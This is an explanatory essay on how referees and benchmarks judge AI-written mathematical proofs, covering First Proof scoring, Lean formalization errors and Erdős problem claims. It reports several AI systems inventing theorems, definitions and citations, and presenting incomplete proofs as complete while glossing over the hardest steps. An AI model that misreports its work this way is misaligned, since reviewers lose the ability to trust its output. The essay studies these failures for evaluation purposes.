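The effect of negative marks is easiest to see in a simplified version of the October scoring. Let a right answer earn 1, a wrong answer −c and a blank 0, and let p be the chance that the system's answer is right. If the system answers, its expected score is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−c) = p(1 + c) − c.

A blank scores 0 for certain, so answering pays only when p(1 + c) is greater than c, that is, when

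p > c/(1 + c).

If wrong answers carry no penalty, as in June, c is 0 and a system should answer whenever it has any chance of being right. With a penalty of ¼, it should answer only if that chance is above 1 in 5, and with a penalty of ½, only if it is above 1 in 3. The lowest mark on the October scale was −1. If every wrong answer received that mark, c would be 1, and a system should answer only if it is more likely than not to be right.

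In practice, referees' marks could average out to something in between, so a system would do best to answer whenever it expected an average above 0. It could also submit an answer openly presented as a partial result, which scored 0, as the survey by Jiang and colleagues explains. Under this rule, ProofCouncil would have scored 0 for its honest failure on Problem 4 in June, while ChatGPT 5.5 Pro could have received a negative mark for inventing a theorem.

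Siege answered five of the ten October problems, and three of its answers reached the threshold. It left Problems 3, 4, 8, 9 and 10 blank, which was the right choice if its chance of answering each correctly was below c/(1 + c), where c is the penalty for a wrong answer. Under the full penalty of one point, that cutoff is one half. With a 30% chance on each, Siege would have expected 1.5 more correct answers and 3.5 more wrong ones, a loss of 2 points. With a 60% chance, it would have expected 3 more correct answers and 2 more wrong ones, a gain of 1 point, so answering would have been better.

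The results don't establish how likely Siege was to solve the problems. Other AI systems solved all five, but they used different models and had web search. A blank answer also doesn't prove that a system considered its chances of success, because it may have found nothing to write.

The published ranking counts only correct answers, so Siege gets no credit for leaving a problem blank rather than submitting a wrong proof. MerLean solved four problems and Siege three, but MerLean also gave the referees six answers that fell below the threshold, while Siege gave them two. If we treat every answer below the threshold as wrong, the simplified scoring gives MerLean 4 − 6c and Siege 3 − 2c, where c is the penalty for a wrong answer. Siege scores higher when c exceeds ¼. With the full penalty (c = 1), Siege scores 1 and MerLean −2.

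Which ranking is more useful depends on who or what has to separate the correct proofs from the wrong ones. If a program can do it, wrong answers do little harm and the system with the most correct proofs is better. If a specialist has to find the error in each wrong proof, a penalty of ¼ seems low. A company that cares mainly about the number of correct proofs it can report still has an incentive to have its system answer every problem.

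### What happens when test models solve a problem first

Before the June test, contributors tried their candidate problems on versions of ChatGPT 5.4 and 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, with a 30-minute limit. To keep the problems secret, they used a service under which the companies retained no data. The organisers wanted to be confident that no standard approach would solve a problem and that its answer did not follow from a nearby proof in the literature. They dropped one candidate because a model immediately reduced it to a published result, and another, at its author's request, after a model's search found a reference from which the answer quickly followed. The models solved none of the ten remaining problems.

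Gilbert, who contributed to the batch, remembers about 20 candidates. One contributor found that the models could solve his problem once he had phrased it suitably. Gilbert's own problem, which combined probability and graph theory, went into the public set and not the benchmark. The models still had trouble with one step, but OpenAI had been announcing results in combinatorics so quickly that Gilbert expected them to solve that step soon.

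This screening is sensible if the aim is to find the limits of the systems' ability, but it means that the June scores are not an estimate of how much of mathematicians' everyday work AI systems can do. Suppose the test models solve five of 20 candidate problems, and a stronger system solves those five and six of the other 15. Its success rate is 55% on all 20 problems, but 40% on the 15 that remain after the organisers discard the five easy ones.

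Screening also distorts comparisons between systems, because it removes the problems that particular models can solve. The organisers had kept only problems that Gemini 3.1 Pro had failed to solve, which put Momus, the Princeton harness built on that model, at a disadvantage. The other three entries relied mainly on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which the contributors had not tried because it was not available without data retention. Momus's developers also reported technical faults that corrupted parts of the run, so its single pass is weak evidence about either the harness or the model.

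The models' failure in screening also cannot serve as a baseline score of zero, because AI systems give different answers on different runs. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem in three attempts out of ten, and the organisers give it one attempt at each candidate problem and discard the ones it solves. It has failed on every remaining problem, but on a second attempt it would still solve about 30% of them, which a careless reader might mistake for progress.

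Other rules raise the scores. Contributors needed problems with short statements and short proofs, which rules out most major theorems. The page limit rose from about five in February to eight in June and 12 in October, but some of the problems that interest mathematicians most have proofs many times longer. The June contributors also worked mostly in the United States, for practical reasons. It is hard to say whether all this outweighs the effect of the screening. First Proof's published timeline for October lists a round of refereeing before problems are selected but does not mention a trial on AI models, so it is unclear whether the June bias applies.

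First Proof's design is good for comparing systems, because they all attempt the same new problems at the same time and the same referees grade them. First Proof also publishes the problems, answers, reports and logs, so anyone who doubts a verdict can read the proof. However, each batch works only once, because a model trained after the publication date may have seen the answers.

### Other tests and other standards

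Unlike First Proof, IMProofBench, a benchmark of research-level proofs, keeps its questions private. Several of its creators also built ProofCouncil. Keeping the questions private lets the developers give a new model the same problems as an old one, which isn't possible with First Proof. But outsiders can't examine the questions or challenge the grades, and the questions stay private only as long as nobody retains what the models receive. According to the February paper by Abouzaid and colleagues, the problems include subquestions that software can grade, while human experts still have to verify the full proofs. The subquestions give a quick sign of whether a system is on the right track, but they can't establish a proof, since a system may reach the right value by a faulty argument.

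Some benchmarks don't use expert graders. FrontierMath, which OpenAI funded, has several hundred unpublished problems whose answers are numbers or symbolic expressions. RealMath takes questions with short answers from recent papers. Both can test systems on far more problems than 30 referees could grade in two days, but neither checks whether a system can justify its answer.

Studies that have experts grade proofs may differ in what they count as correct. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026), which uses a partly automated procedure, sorts submissions into Correct, Partial and Major Issues. A Correct proof may omit only steps that follow easily from the field's standard methods. A proof with a gap in the derivation, even one that isn't central, counts as Partial. First Proof's June referees would have passed many such proofs with minor revisions. The challenge also accepted formal code, and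 graded it as Partial if it assumed a known theorem without proving it. In an ordinary paper, a mathematician would just cite the theorem.

*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes a much looser standard called "FirstProof-Eval". It accepts concise outlines and expert-level sketches. A gap is minor if the text states the needed claim and gives a coherent route to it, and nobody has verified a reason why the route fails. This holds even when the missing lemma is nontrivial and a reader could not readily fill it in. Despite its name, the standard differs from the rule First Proof used in June, which required the referee to be confident that a repair would work.

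The difference can determine whether an answer passes. On June's Problem 10, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro gave a coherent strategy but did not prove its central lemmas, and one referee thought the approach worked but needed a significant amount of further argument. All three referees asked for major revisions, so the answer failed. It could plausibly have passed under FirstProof-Eval. The same paper contains a stricter policy, modelled on olympiad marking, that counts any missing nontrivial argument as substantial. Without the grading policy, readers can't tell whether a success rate refers to finished proofs or promising outlines.

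Researchers have also tried to replace the referees with AI models. In *QEDBench* (2026), experts with doctoral-level training and AI judges scored the same university-level proofs from 0 to 1. The AI judges systematically gave higher scores than the experts, by as much as 0.18 on average for Claude Opus 4.5. The figure may not apply to current models or research-level proofs, because those judges are now several generations old and coursework is easier to grade than research. Leniency is a more dangerous bias here than harshness, because it lets wrong proofs through.

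The UCLA group's later work on the First Proof problems shows how much a result can depend on who or what grades it. In September 2026, Jiang and colleagues ran a new harness called Ansatz on the June problems and reported ten passes out of ten, compared with six for the best official entry. An AI verifier accepted nine of the solutions as complete, and the group counted the tenth as a pass although it was only partial. No expert graded the new proofs, and the group says its outcomes are different from expert validation. Ansatz also used a newer model and had more time on the two hardest problems.

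In one experiment, the AI agents that proposed intermediate claims also reviewed them, and rejected 3 of 831. A separate AI verifier then examined 206 of the accepted claims and rejected 20. One of these rejections led the researchers to withdraw a problem they had marked as solved. The sample was not random, so the overall share of bad claims could be higher or lower than one in ten.

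## Checking that the proof answers the question asked

Before reading the argument, a referee has to compare the theorem an AI system proved with the problem it was given, because a proof can be correct in every line and still be useless if it proves something else.

A proof can differ from the question asked and still answer it if it proves a stronger statement. For the earlier claim that n³ − n is a multiple of 24 for every odd n, a proof that it is a multiple of 12 concludes too little, and a proof only for odd numbers above 100 covers too few cases. But a proof for every n that is odd or a multiple of 8 would be enough, since it includes every odd n. A counterexample can instead address a weaker statement than the one asked about, because refuting a weak form of a conjecture also refutes the stronger form.

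### Answers to a different question

In First Proof's June 2026 batch, the Princeton harness Momus twice tried to prove something false: that an order-reversing symmetry of one object does not extend to a larger one (Problem 8), and that a certain structure does not exist (Problem 1). Abouzaid and colleagues report that on Problem 1 Momus also added an unnecessary hypothesis and spent most of its text verifying it. A referee who started with the details would have checked a lot of mathematics before finding out that it was irrelevant.

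For Problem 4, the UCLA Moonshot Harness proved only a weaker theorem that follows from standard facts. Its long answer contained an estimate that also appears in the human solution, but the harness never used it to prove anything. Problem 5 was whether a certain random process has at most one invariant measure, roughly a probability distribution that the process leaves unchanged. The harness showed that one particular distribution is invariant, which mathematicians already knew. It then listed conditions that would rule out any others, but did not show that any of these conditions held. The referees rejected both answers.

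Special cases are harder to judge. In Problem 3, some weights add up to 1, and each is kept independently with probability p. The problem is to find the values of p for which the kept weights total at least p with probability at least p, whatever the weights are. For example, p = 0.4 fails for three equal weights, because at least two must be kept to total 0.4 or more, and the probability of that is only 0.352.

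ProofCouncil found counterexamples for every p between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2. It proved the inequality for p = 1/k for every positive whole number k, and for p = 2/k when k is at least 6. It left most values below 1/3 undecided, but all three referees recommended minor revisions and the answer passed. The contributors had no complete answer either. They had proved the inequality for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶, and suspected that proving it for all p up to 1/3 might be as hard as a conjecture that has been open for almost 40 years. The referees seem to have judged ProofCouncil's answer by what anyone could prove rather than by the wording of the question. Momus also proved the case p = 1/k, using an argument already in the literature, but claimed that the inequality holds only for 0 and these fractions. ProofCouncil's result for 2/7 disproves this claim, and the referees rejected Momus's answer.

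An AI system can also assume what it has to prove. Problem 2 was to show that √3 is the lower limit for the proportions of a certain kind of Möbius band, a strip with its ends joined after a half twist. Its contributor, Richard Schwartz, had published a similar theorem about bands of real paper, which keep their lengths when folded. That theorem does not apply to Problem 2, where the maps stretch some edges and shrink others. Momus applied it as if it covered all such bands, and so essentially assumed the statement to be proved. The theorem that ChatGPT 5.5 Pro invented for Problem 4 had the same effect, since it trivially implied the desired result. A referee can test for this by crossing out the cited theorem and checking how much of the argument remains.

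Problem 10 concerns a property called proper proximality. Momus made up a definition of it and cited a paper older than the general concept, so its argument was about a different property with the same name. Someone who compared only the wording of the theorem and the problem would have found no difference.

Other questions leave room for opinion about what counts as an answer. Problem 9 asked for a "combinatorial interpretation" of certain numbers, which means, roughly, a description of something they count. Three systems gave three correct interpretations, none the same as the contributors'. The referees thought all three somewhat unnatural but passed them. Momus failed because it only suggested a strategy that might lead to an interpretation.

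### Google DeepMind's study of 700 Erdős problems

First Proof's contributors could explain what they had meant, but Paul Erdős died in 1996, and his problems survive as short statements scattered over many papers. The difficulty of working out what he meant is a main finding of *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, by Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026). In December 2025 they ran Aletheia, a research agent built on Google's Gemini Deep Think, on all 700 problems then listed as open on Thomas Bloom's website, which collects Erdős's problems.

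| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Open problems given to Aletheia | 700 |
| Answers that Aletheia's own verifier considered potentially correct | 212 |
| Candidates for specialists after a first human review | 27 |
| Correct answers to the question Erdős intended | 13 |
| Apparently new solutions, including two to only part of a problem | 4 |

The verifier is an AI component that reads answers in ordinary language. The team did not grade the 488 answers the verifier rejected, so it may have missed some correct ones. Most of the first human reviewers were not specialists in the relevant areas, and they accepted some errors of judgement for the sake of speed. Specialists then examined the remaining 27 answers and consulted outside experts when a proof was correct but might not be new.

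Of the 212 answers, the team set 12 aside as ambiguous, in some cases because the question was open-ended. It judged 137 of the other 200 (68.5%) fundamentally flawed and 63 (31.5%) technically correct. Some of the 63 never reached the specialists. Only 13 of the 63, or 6.5% of the 200, solved the problem Erdős had in mind.

The other 50 were valid proofs of a misread question, and the misreading often made the question trivial. Most misreadings came from technical terms with more than one accepted meaning, such as "convolution", which can refer to two different operations. Bloom's site explains which meanings it uses, but the team had not given Aletheia those explanations, so a better prompt might have prevented some of these failures. In other cases, the site or Erdős had left out a condition or copied something wrongly.

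Problem 654 shows how much a condition can matter. The question is whether, given n points in the plane with no four on a circle, some point must have nearly n different distances to the others. Aletheia placed half the points on the x-axis and half on the y-axis, each half in pairs symmetric about the origin. From a point on either axis, the two members of each pair on the other axis are equally far away, so the n/2 points there produce only n/4 distances. The remaining points on its own axis add fewer than n/2, so the total is below 3n/4.

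This settles the question as the site stated it. But half of Aletheia's points lie on one line, and Erdős had posed a weaker question in two earlier papers, with the extra condition that no three points lie on a line. Aletheia also attempted that version, but got it wrong. Feng and colleagues therefore counted the problem as only partly solved.

Even a careful comparison with the website can miss an error in the website's statement of the problem. For Problem 75, which is about infinite graphs, Aletheia correctly derived an answer to the listed question from a published theorem. After consulting outside experts, the team discovered that Erdős had intended a different question. The site had accurately copied the question from a 1995 paper in which he misstated the problem, although he stated it correctly in two other papers.

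Nine of the 13 successes already had solutions in the literature. Aletheia had pointed to five of these and apparently rediscovered the other four. The team thought that none of the four results with no known earlier solution was substantial enough for a research paper by itself. The team found it easier to check the mathematics than to work out whether each answer addressed the right problem and whether it was already published.

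### What remains to check after Lean accepts a proof

Feng and colleagues point out that formal verification would not have removed these difficulties, because Lean checks only the proof of the formal statement. The referee still has to compare that statement, its definitions and any extra assumptions with the original problem.

A definition from *Formal Conjectures* (2026), an open collection of problems in Lean that Google DeepMind maintains, shows what can go wrong. Suppose a conjecture is about polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, such as 3x² + x + 5. An early version of the definition required this of a polynomial f:

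`∀ i : ℕ, Odd (f.coeff i)`

The definition requires the coefficient of xⁱ to be odd for every natural number i. But Lean gives a polynomial a coefficient for every power of x, and the coefficients above its highest power are 0, which is even, so no polynomial meets the definition. For example, 3x² + x + 5 fails because its coefficient of x³ is 0.

As a result, any theorem that starts "for every polynomial with odd coefficients" becomes true, whatever follows, because there are no such polynomials to check. Lean would accept a short proof that all of them have a certain property, and another short proof that none of them do. The corrected definition adds the missing condition, that i is at most the degree of f:

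`∀ i ≤ f.natDegree, Odd (f.coeff i)`

The theorem itself might refer only to `HasOddCoeffs f`, which looks right. A referee has to open the definition to see the mistake.

Extra assumptions can weaken a formal theorem just as badly. *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026) reports that its author had GPT-5.6 Sol formalize almost an entire paper in August 2026, which took eight days of continuous work. A comparison with the manuscript then showed that two branches of the main theorem still relied on hypotheses that the model had not derived from the paper's assumptions.

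The proof that Lean checks may also differ from the one in the paper. For *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026), ChatGPT drafted a proof and Aristotle, a theorem-proving system from the company Harmonic, formalized the results. The authors later found that a map in the draft lacked a property the argument needed, which confused them because the Lean proof was already finished. They translated the Lean code back into ordinary language and found that Aristotle had replaced the faulty map with one that worked. Lean had therefore verified the theorem, but not ChatGPT's written argument for it.

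### How formal statements go wrong

Contributors to *Formal Conjectures* have fixed 291 statements that did not match the intended problem. The collection sorts these mistakes into six types:

| Type of mistake | Cases fixed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting the source | 140 | Leaving out a condition that the source states |
| Misunderstanding how Lean represents things | 103 | Forgetting that Lean's natural numbers include 0 |
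| Missing an unstated convention | 23 | The source means "for all sufficiently large N" but does not say so |
| Repeating a misreported problem | 15 | "At most" in one paper is missing from a later one |
| Misusing Lean's syntax | 9 | A bracket in the wrong place |
| Copying a mathematical error in the source | 1 | Erdős Problem 728 |

The first, second and fifth types are translation errors, and together account for 252 of the 291 cases. That share probably overstates how often translation is the cause, because a Lean expert can spot a misplaced bracket without knowing the field, while noticing a flawed source takes a specialist.

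The collection's maintainers also audited a fixed set of 100 statements and found at least 14 unfaithful ones. Seven of these were still valid problems, at least as hard as the originals, and four were impossible to prove as written. Only three weakened the intended claim, so an AI system could get credit for proving too little. But half of the set was textbook results and simple supporting facts, which are easier to state correctly than research problems, so the error rate for open conjectures could be higher.

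Mistakes of this kind have affected several claims that AI solved an Erdős problem. The formal statement of Problem 124 contained an unintended extra hypothesis, which was harmless because Aristotle's proof did not use it. But Feng and colleagues note that the problem's original wording was also flawed, which made the solution an easy consequence of known results. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), Kevin Barreto's first AI-assisted proof settled one version of Problem 728, but nobody was sure it was the intended one. After further work with GPT-5.2 Pro, Aristotle produced another formal proof on 6 January 2026, and participants then accepted the problem as fully solved.

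AlphaProof Nexus, a DeepMind system that searches for Lean proofs, resolved nine of the 353 statements about Erdős problems that it attempted. *Formal Conjectures* counts these as nine problems, but Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, trace them to seven and count only four as unambiguously resolved. Of the other three, the system settled two of the three parts of one problem and only a variant of another. The last, Problem 741, depends on the meaning of "density", a measure of what share of the whole numbers a set contains. The system disproved the claim for exact density and proved it for upper density, but the lower-density version was still open. Lean had accepted all nine proofs, so the disagreement was only about which questions they answered.

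### Catching a wrong statement

Human reviewers who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics review every statement submitted to *Formal Conjectures*. Contributors must also prove small facts about each new definition. For example, a test that 3x² + x + 5 has odd coefficients would have exposed the faulty definition. Such tests and other basic facts about definitions make up 36% of the collection's 7,559 statements.

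The maintainers also have AlphaProof regularly try to prove and disprove the statements. Most of the statements it manages to prove or disprove turn out, on inspection, to be wrong formalizations. A surprisingly easy Lean proof of a hard conjecture is therefore a reason to reread the formal statement. Reviewers also use language models to compare formal statements with their sources. Jiang and colleagues warn in their survey that an AI model's score for how well two statements match may save reviewers time but cannot establish that the statements mean the same thing.

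Once people trust a statement, software can check that an AI system has proved exactly that statement. Adamczewski and Bloom use Comparator, a program from the organisation that develops Lean. It accepts a submission only if the theorem is identical to a trusted copy, all the definitions it depends on are unchanged, and the proof uses no axioms beyond Lean's standard three. An AI system therefore can't succeed by redefining a term such as "odd". Comparator can't detect a mistake in the trusted copy, so Bloom reviewed the 18 statements in their benchmark that came from automatic translation.

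It also helps if someone other than the prover writes the statement beforehand. OpenAI's formal proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, uses the statement already in *Formal Conjectures* with only technical changes. Readers can therefore see that the proof covers two of the four alternatives in the official prize problem.

*Fel's Conjecture on Syzygies of Numerical Semigroups* (2026) reports that an AI system called AxiomProver was given a description of the conjecture in ordinary language and told to "state and prove" it in Lean. The system wrote the statement and the proof in separate files, so a referee could concentrate on the statement, but the system itself had chosen the formal statement it would have to prove.

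The risk also depends on the subject. *OEIS Open* (2026) uses conjectures about sequences of whole numbers, which can usually be stated with only integers and elementary operations. Other fields need long chains of definitions, and a referee may have to check every one. Checking can easily fall behind when proofs arrive in large numbers. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% of the results OpenAI released in October 2026 came with complete Lean proofs, but that four days later nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

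## Finding gaps and errors in the argument

After confirming that the theorem answers the question, a referee must decide whether the proof supports the theorem. A fatal error can be anywhere in a dozen pages of technical text, so experts have ways of finding likely problems before checking every line.

### Testing a proof before reading every line

The primes 5, 13 and 17 all leave remainder 1 when divided by 4. Here is an attempt to prove that there are infinitely many primes of this kind.

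Suppose only finitely many primes leave remainder 1 when divided by 4, and list them. Let N be 4 times their product, plus 1. Since N leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4, it has a prime factor that does so too. That prime cannot be on the list, because dividing N by any prime on the list leaves remainder 1. So the list was incomplete, which is a contradiction.

The theorem is true, so testing its conclusion cannot expose an error in this proof. An expert would first look for the hardest step. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes uses much the same method, and the main addition here is the claim that N has a prime factor that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4. The expert would then test that claim on the smallest possible case. If 5 were the only prime on the list, N would be 4 × 5 + 1 = 21, which is 3 × 7, and both 3 and 7 leave remainder 3, so the proof fails. Squaring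 the product before multiplying by 4 repairs the proof, because a standard theorem shows that every prime factor of the new N leaves remainder 1. With only 5 on the list, N becomes 4 × 25 + 1 = 101, a prime that leaves remainder 1.

Extreme cases can also reveal errors. Problem 3 of First Proof's June batch was to determine when randomly kept weights total at least p with probability at least p. If a single item has all the weight, that probability is exactly p, the item's own chance of being kept. The inequality is then an equality, so an argument that loses anything in an estimate covering this case must contain a mistake.

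Experts also try to refute each new lemma separately. The UCLA Moonshot Harness based its answer to Problem 3 on a comparison theorem, and Abouzaid and colleagues report that the referees constructed an explicit counterexample to it. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro also relied on a comparison lemma, and the referees noticed that even a slightly weaker version would imply a form of an open conjecture. Such a lemma needs a very good proof, but ChatGPT only cited a source that did not contain the lemma.

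### Studies of mathematicians reading proofs

In *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, Weber (2008) watched eight mathematicians judge short arguments in number theory. Seven of them worked out the structure of each argument, mainly by checking what it assumed, before going through it line by line. One argument was supposed to show that if n² is a multiple of 3, then so is n, but its second line set n equal to 3m. One mathematician immediately rejected it for assuming the conclusion.

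Between them, the eight readers considered 225 statements. They accepted 122 immediately, rejected 20 and could not settle six. They had doubts about the other 77 but convinced themselves. In 48 of these cases they reasoned from the properties of the numbers involved, though this amounted to a proof of the step in only 15. In 19 cases they relied on examples. In six of those they had looked for a counterexample without finding one, and in two they had tried a single number.

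This is weaker evidence than a proof needs, but the readers used their knowledge to choose the examples. One analyst told Weber that in analysis he could rely on a large stock of examples and counterexamples, but in an unfamiliar field he had to check every step logically. Four of the eight said they were quicker to assume a dubious statement was wrong if a student had written it. With a colleague's proof, they would work harder to find out what the author meant.

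Weber and Mejía-Ramos interviewed nine more mathematicians, all successful researchers, for *Why and how mathematicians read proofs* (2011). One admitted that he doesn't always check every step, even as a referee. He asks what the author needs to show, finds the big idea and checks whether it will work, because he thinks the details will then probably work too. Another sometimes keeps notes in two columns, following the proof in one and applying its technique to a special case in the other. All nine said that examples increased their confidence in a proof.

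Mathematicians may not read the way they say they do. In *Watching Mathematicians Read Mathematics*, Inglis and Alcock (2018) recorded the eye movements of ten mathematicians as each read a research paper of their own choice. The papers were 4 to 53 pages long, and the readers took 17 to 65 minutes. The researchers counted a reader as skimming if their attention reached the last third of the paper within the first third of the time. None of the ten skimmed by this measure, although 92% of the mathematicians in an earlier survey had agreed that they often skim a proof before reading it line by line.

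The mathematicians may have misremembered their habits. Inglis and Alcock also suggest that the whole session, up to an hour long, may have been what mathematicians call a skim. The readers had to understand the paper well enough to summarise it, and a referee looking for errors might read differently. The studies support checking the structure and trying examples, but they do not show that referees follow any fixed order.

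### How scaling exposed a false inequality

Problem 4 of the June batch concerns two four-dimensional boxes, R and S, with side lengths R₁ ≤ R₂ ≤ R₃ ≤ R₄ and S₁ ≤ S₂ ≤ S₃ ≤ S₄. A map takes R to S and the boundary of R to the boundary of S, covers S once in a certain technical sense, and never increases the area of a surface. The shortest side of R is at most k times the shortest side of S, where k is a positive constant that does not depend on the boxes. The task is to find a k for which at least one of these inequalities must hold:

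R₃R₄ > kS₃S₄

R₁R₂R₃R₄ > kS₁S₂^(1/2)S₃^(3/2)S₄

Enlarging both boxes by a factor c and adjusting the map to match preserves all the assumptions, because the map still never increases area. Each side of the first inequality is a product of two lengths, so both sides are multiplied by c². In the second, the left side is a product of four lengths, and the powers on the right add up to 1 + 1/2 + 3/2 + 1 = 4, so both sides are multiplied by c⁴. Rescaling therefore doesn't change whether either inequality holds.

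The answer from Momus, the Princeton harness, contained two other inequalities on its first page. A referee pointed out that enlarging both boxes by a factor of c multiplies their left sides by c⁴ and their right sides by c⁵. Suppose the left side of such an inequality is supposed to be always at least as large as the right, and the two sides are 10 and 2 for some pair of boxes. Making the boxes ten times larger changes the left side to 10 × 10⁴ = 100,000 and the right side to 2 × 10⁵ = 200,000, so the inequality is false.

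The same thing happens whatever the starting values. If the two sides are positive numbers A and B, the claim for the enlarged boxes is

c⁴A ≥ c⁵B, which simplifies to A ≥ cB.

The inequality cannot hold at every scale. If the claim is cB ≤ A, it fails when c is greater than A/B, so the referee can disprove it by enlarging the boxes. If the claim is A ≤ cB, it fails when c is less than A/B, so the referee can shrink the boxes instead.

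Physicists use the same idea when they check units, since an area in square metres can't be compared with a volume in cubic metres. The test takes about a minute and requires almost none of the geometry behind Problem 4. It catches only inequalities whose powers don't match, so other false inequalities can pass it. Another referee gave Momus some credit because the text suggested that the system had detected a problem in its argument.

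### Too little detail at the hardest step

Other answers gave hardly any argument at the crucial point, so they contained no obviously false statement there. Abouzaid and colleagues call this a recurring theme in the June referee reports, with the AI systems writing out the routine parts in meticulous detail and glossing over the hardest steps. Even some correct answers had a milder form of the problem. The UCLA harness justified one step of Problem 9 by writing "because (d-1)-b=d-b-1". On Problem 7, in topology, all four systems explained standard facts at unnecessary length but left out some of the less standard arguments.

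In Problem 8, about extending a symmetry to a larger object, the contributors expected the hardest step to be verifying that the extension was well defined. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro wrote a generally clear answer but spent a long time on easy material. It covered the most crucial step in one vague paragraph, where it claimed that the result followed by standard arguments and cited important but irrelevant works. The referees said that standard arguments were not enough, and all recommended rejection.

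The UCLA harness wrote a more confusing answer to the same problem but made more progress. The referees found major gaps or incomprehensible explanations in two of its lemmas, and correct but obscure proofs of others. They thought an expert might, with substantial effort, turn its ideas into a complete proof, so they asked for major revisions, which was a better verdict than the clearer answer received.

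Problem 6 asks for a proof that every tree of a certain kind, with a whole number attached to each vertex, has a vertex with a special property. Its contributors had spent four to five months on it. Momus listed definitions, did some preliminary calculations, divided the proof into cases and solved an easy one. The referees found no mathematical errors until the end, where Momus used an unjustified claim to declare the proof complete. A reader who looked for the hard case, instead of only checking each line, would have noticed that it was missing.

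On Problem 9, Momus described its solution as partial at the start, then wrote much of the rest as if the solution were complete. Some sentences had no mathematical meaning. One referred to evaluating a "ring at a vector space", but a ring is a set of things that can be added and multiplied, not a function that can be evaluated. The referees also noticed words such as "exactly" and "strictly" in unnatural places. Because Momus's run had technical faults, its failures are weaker evidence about AI systems in general than those of ChatGPT 5.5 Pro.

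The prompt's instructions to ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to work very hard and not to return until it had a complete proof may have contributed to the pattern, since they could encourage a system to present an incomplete proof as finished. Whatever the cause, a referee can look for the point where the explanation suddenly gets shorter, even if the prose is equally polished throughout.

The small number of errors found also suggests that a few decisive steps caused most of the failures. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) used an AI model to extract the distinct errors from the referees' reports on 13 flawed June answers, leaving out the system whose answers had the most errors. It found 24, fewer than two per answer. The true number could be higher, because a referee who has found a fatal error has little reason to look for more.

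### Correct proofs that are hard to check

Some of the correct June answers still gave the referees trouble. ProofCouncil's solution to Problem 1 included a description of its strategy halfway through. One referee called this description "at best misleading" and at worst simply false, but the proof did not depend on it and all the technical details were right. A referee who looked for the main idea first could have trusted the description, found that the strategy did not work, and rejected a correct proof. An overview can guide the reading, but it is safer to check what the lemmas prove before deciding that the argument has failed.

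The editors judged the UCLA harness's solution to Problem 6 "essentially flawless", but one referee found it quite difficult to check line by line because the technical arguments were unmotivated and mixed in with one another. When an author proves one lemma at a time, the referee can check each lemma and then remember only its statement. In a text like this one, the referee has to keep several unfinished arguments in mind, often without knowing why the author needs them.

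On Problem 7, the same harness used "admissible" throughout its answer without defining it. The referees guessed that it meant a condition from the problem statement, and on that reading the proof was correct. A lemma that contains an undefined term may be true under one meaning and false under another. The author of a journal paper could have clarified the meaning by email. The referees agreed that the answer was not fit for publication, partly because it was far too long, but it passed with minor revisions because the mathematics was right.

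A less serious omission also slowed the referees of ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's answer to Problem 7. Topologists have several frameworks for calculating homology, which roughly measures the holes in a shape, and the answer did not say which one it used. The only clue was the word "cellular" near the end. The calculation was right, and the answer was graded "essentially flawless".

### Errors in other AI proofs

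Experts have found similar mistakes in *IMProofBench* (2025), where the people who wrote the questions also classify the errors in the models' answers. Logical errors are the most common kind. The models often introduce unfounded assumptions or claim that one statement implies another when it does not. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the 2026 models added to the benchmark later, made logical errors in 40% of its answers, while every other kind of error, including invented facts, occurred in well under 20%.

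*Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) draws on comments by contributors to First Proof's February batch about the answers they got from AI models. It sorts the failures into four patterns, including fabricated citations and "premise smuggling", in which a proof relies on an assumption it has not justified. The paper notes that giving a model access to documents, a common remedy for false citations, does not address smuggled premises. Its own experiment used only eight proofs by Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and weaker model, so the categories are more useful than any frequencies from that test.

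Some evidence suggests that newer models make fewer and subtler mistakes. Scores were higher in October, and First Proof reported that leading models cited the literature substantially better than before. But the reviewers judged Humanize, the system that solved nothing, generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, a leading model from December 2025. The announcement doesn't classify the mathematical errors, so readers can't tell from it whether the remaining failures differ in kind.

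*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that an AI checking system called OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints, including ones on well-known problems in geometry and analysis. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed, but the main conclusions still held after revision. Most of the faults found in the first days after OpenAI's much larger October release were also repairable. Leech and colleagues counted 14 repaired proofs and three withdrawn ones. These proofs seem sounder than many of the failed First Proof answers, but OpenAI selected them for release, while First Proof graded every answer it received.

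An expert can take a long time to find a fundamental flaw in a well-written AI paper, as *K2-Horizon* (2026) notes, and AI reviewers can miss it too. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes a manuscript by Q. Tang about whether two constructions in representation theory give the same result. GPT-6 Pro drafted the proof and Codex, an OpenAI coding tool, reviewed it, but OSVerify then found a major error. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, and three more reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing wrong. OSVerify then found another error that invalidated the repaired proof.

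## Checking citations and borrowed results

A proof can also fail because of a result it takes from the literature. The error is then partly outside the text, and a referee who reads only the proof may not see it. To check an imported lemma, a referee has to answer five questions:

1. Does the source exist?
2. Does it contain the stated result?
3. Do the conditions of that result hold where the proof uses it?
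4. Is its conclusion as strong as the proof needs?
5. Is the source itself sound?

Anyone with access to a library can check whether a source exists and contains the cited result, but judging whether the result applies in the proof takes someone who understands both the result and the proof.

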